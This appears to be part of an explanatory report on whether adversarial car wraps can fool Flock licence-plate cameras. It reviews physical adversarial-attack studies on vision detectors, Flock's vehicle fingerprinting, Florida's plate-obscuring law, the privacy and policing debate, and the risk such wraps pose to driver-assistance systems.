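After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, the police had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates but no plate number. According to Fortune (2026), a search of more than 70 Flock cameras in Providence found the car had passed 14 times in under two weeks. Even a wrap that hid a car on 80% of its passes would have only about a 4% chance of hiding it on all 14, if the passes were independent.

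Some systems also have triggers that a wrap doesn't affect, such as a direct search for plates. Gadget Review's *A Free Tool Is Helping Drivers Dodge Automatic License Plate Readers* describes newer roadside sensors that link Bluetooth signals from personal devices to a plate. Printed film would not affect those signals.

### Tests on whole systems

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of detector and printed pattern meant to hide stop signs. They filmed the signs from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, then used the measured detection rates in a driving simulator. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph because it always began tracking the sign before it had to brake. In one case, the car needed about 15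 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

The simulation may have underestimated how often the car would lose track of a real sign, because within each stretch of road it dropped detections at random, as if frames were independent. Real misses come in clusters, and a tracker stops tracking an object after several misses in a row. The result also depended on the settings, and with gentler braking, one of the attacks caused violations in up to half the runs. When the team redesigned the attacks to account for the whole driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

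A plate reader is harder to evade than the simulated car because it doesn't have to detect anything in time to brake. A detection in the last frame is as good as one in the first. But each car is in the plate reader's view for a much shorter time than a stop sign is in a driver's view.

The same group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then used public detectors to make printed sign attacks and tested them on four recent car models from popular brands, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two hid a stop sign from one of the car models in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies' transfer tests.

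Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for as little as one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the car's approach, so the team estimates its chance of success by multiplying the success rates for successive stretches of road. One attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Its estimated chance of success against the whole system was 6.6%.

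Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on real cars, but their road tests don't fit that explanation well. The one model without the memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the model that two attacks fooled had the memory. A simpler explanation is that the commercial detectors differed too much from the public ones. If so, the result is directly relevant to plate readers, because a wrap's designer usually has to work from public detectors too. The tests also took place in bright sun and at only 5 mph, a speed that gave the cars more than 20 seconds to detect each sign.

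*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US military by the research organisation RAND, tested printed patches on a Jeep filmed by a drone. The team knew the detectors' internals, and its digital patches had cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. This limit matters little for a camera close enough to read a plate.

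Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack worked 99% of the time, the software would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough to track it. But a roadside camera may have a car in view for only one second, or about 30 frames at the rate the calculation implies. If misses are independent, the camera would miss the car entirely on about 74% of passes (0.99^30). RAND's argument therefore depends on long videos, although the Peugeot wrap's success rate was far below 99%.

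### Searching for a car by its looks

Flock Safety's software also records a "Vehicle Fingerprint", which includes features such as body type, decals and racks, according to a company product sheet. Another sheet lists the ability to handle partial, missing or covered plates, and police can search the fingerprint for up to 30 days, according to the same sheet. A user can enter "Blue Toyota Corolla, bumper stickers", for example, or look for vehicles that often travel together, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

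If the detector misses the car in every frame, the software can't make a fingerprint of it. A wrap might also cause the software to record the wrong colour or make. But if the detector finds the car even once, the wrap makes it unusually easy to identify. The Providence police found a gray Nissan, which is a common car. A witness's description of a car covered in a computed pattern would fit almost no other car in the city, and an officer looking through pictures will recognise it at a glance.

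RAND's team noticed a similar problem with metal reflectors that confuse radar software. The reflectors produce bright spots that draw attention to the area and may prompt an analyst to send another sensor for a closer look.

### Plate laws and body wraps

Florida's law is clearer about printed plate borders than about wraps. It forbids applying material "onto or around any license plate" that interferes with the plate's legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record its details. *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (Florida House of Representatives, 2025) raised a knowing violation from a non-criminal traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanor from 1 October 2025.

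A border that makes plate readers fail seems to be illegal under this wording even if it covers no part of the plate. The Texas researchers argue that their rim is legal in Texas, but that argument would probably not work in Florida.

The act also created a separate offence covering any "manual, electronic, or mechanical device" meant to hide or switch a plate, or to interfere with recording it (The Florida Senate, *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties*, 2025). Buying or owning one is a second-degree misdemeanor, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanor, and using one to commit a crime or escape afterwards is a felony. The changes confused drivers with ordinary plate frames, and an analyst interviewed by News4JAX (2025) advised them to remove any frame that might cover part of the plate.

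Neither provision mentions bodywork. A prosecutor could argue that film on a car's boot lid is "around" the plate, and that a wrap which stops the camera from saving a picture interferes with recording the plate. The owner could answer that the plate is in plain view and that any camera that takes a picture will record it. A sheet of vinyl also may not count as a "device". If a court decided that it did, a seller who had advertised it as a way to beat plate readers would struggle to deny its purpose.

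Cluley wrote in August 2026 that it "remains to be seen" whether such a wrap could become an offence. The answer may differ by state, and a legislature could settle the question by extending its plate law to the whole vehicle.

### Privacy, policing and road safety

Swearingen started his project because he wanted to attend a protest and felt uncomfortable about being tracked, according to Cluley. Swearingen describes the patterns as a way to opt out of tracking. Drivers have few other ways to opt out, since cars must display plates and, as The Texas Tribune notes, police don't need a warrant to search Flock's records.

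Misuse of the cameras strengthens his case. An internal investigation in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, found that an officer had used them more than 40 times to track a former partner (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*). EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used prejudicial language about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. In 2025, Illinois's secretary of state announced that Flock had broken state law by letting US Customs and Border Protection use cameras in the state (Fortune, 2026).

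Supporters of the cameras point to cases like the Brown University shooting. Flock told Axios that it had aided about a million police investigations in the previous year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. The company's figures don't show how many cases the police would have solved anyway. But a wrap that works for a protester works equally well for a driver fleeing a hit-and-run, the kind of crime that News4JAX says supporters of Florida's law had in mind. Flock also argues, in its guide to the constitutional questions, that elected councils usually approve the cameras, so on that view a driver who evades them overrides a public decision.

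Political limits can protect every driver, not just those who own a wrap. Denver ended its arrangement with Flock in February 2026, and Flock has since cut its default storage period from 30 days to one week in some places, Axios reports. Shorter storage also leaves operators fewer old pictures to search again with a retrained detector. The campaign group DeFlock considers such concessions inadequate and wants the cameras removed.

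A separate objection is that a wrap may endanger other road users. Its owner can't choose which cameras it fools, and one of them may belong to the driver-assistance system of the car behind. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested an adversarial T-shirt in the same simulator as the stop signs, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, even before the team improved the pattern. The team published no collision figures for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so weak detectors may have caused some of those crashes.

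Many driver-assistance systems use radar as well as cameras, and a wrapped car is a larger object to detect than a pedestrian. But extra sensors help only if the software combines their data properly. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to RAND's account of the official investigation, the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and discarded its record of her movement each time. Uber later corrected this. A wrap that makes a detector switch between "car", "truck" and "suitcase" could cause a similar failure in any system with the same fault.

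None of the full-size wrap tests included a driver-assistance system, so the risk that one would miss a wrapped car is unknown. It is probably small for an ordinary car in moving traffic, because the system in the vehicle behind can watch it for many seconds. A wrapped car that has broken down just beyond a bend would be more dangerous.

### What outsiders can't test

IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, has ranked plate readers from Motorola, Axis, Genetec and others. It reports that Flock repeatedly refused to sell it a camera, even at full price. Flock replied that controlled testing at one point in time does not reflect real conditions, and that its product is a whole system rather than a camera. The second point is reasonable, since this section's examples show how much the result can depend on the rest of the system, but it is also a good reason to let someone test the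 whole system.

The public figures mostly concern false alerts. Jalopnik cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. Like the Roseville count, that figure leaves out cars the cameras missed. Outsiders don't know how many frames Flock's cameras take per pass, how many detections they need, or how often they miss an unwrapped car. Without that miss rate, they can't tell how many misses a wrap adds.

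A useful test could be small. A camera that missed a wrapped car on 5% of passes would have just under a 5% chance of recording 59 passes in a row. So 59 passes without a miss would be fairly good evidence that the wrap hides the car on fewer than 5% of passes, provided the testers spread them over different days, hours and cameras. They would also need a similar number of passes with the unwrapped car for comparison, and access to the operator's records to see which passes the system saved.
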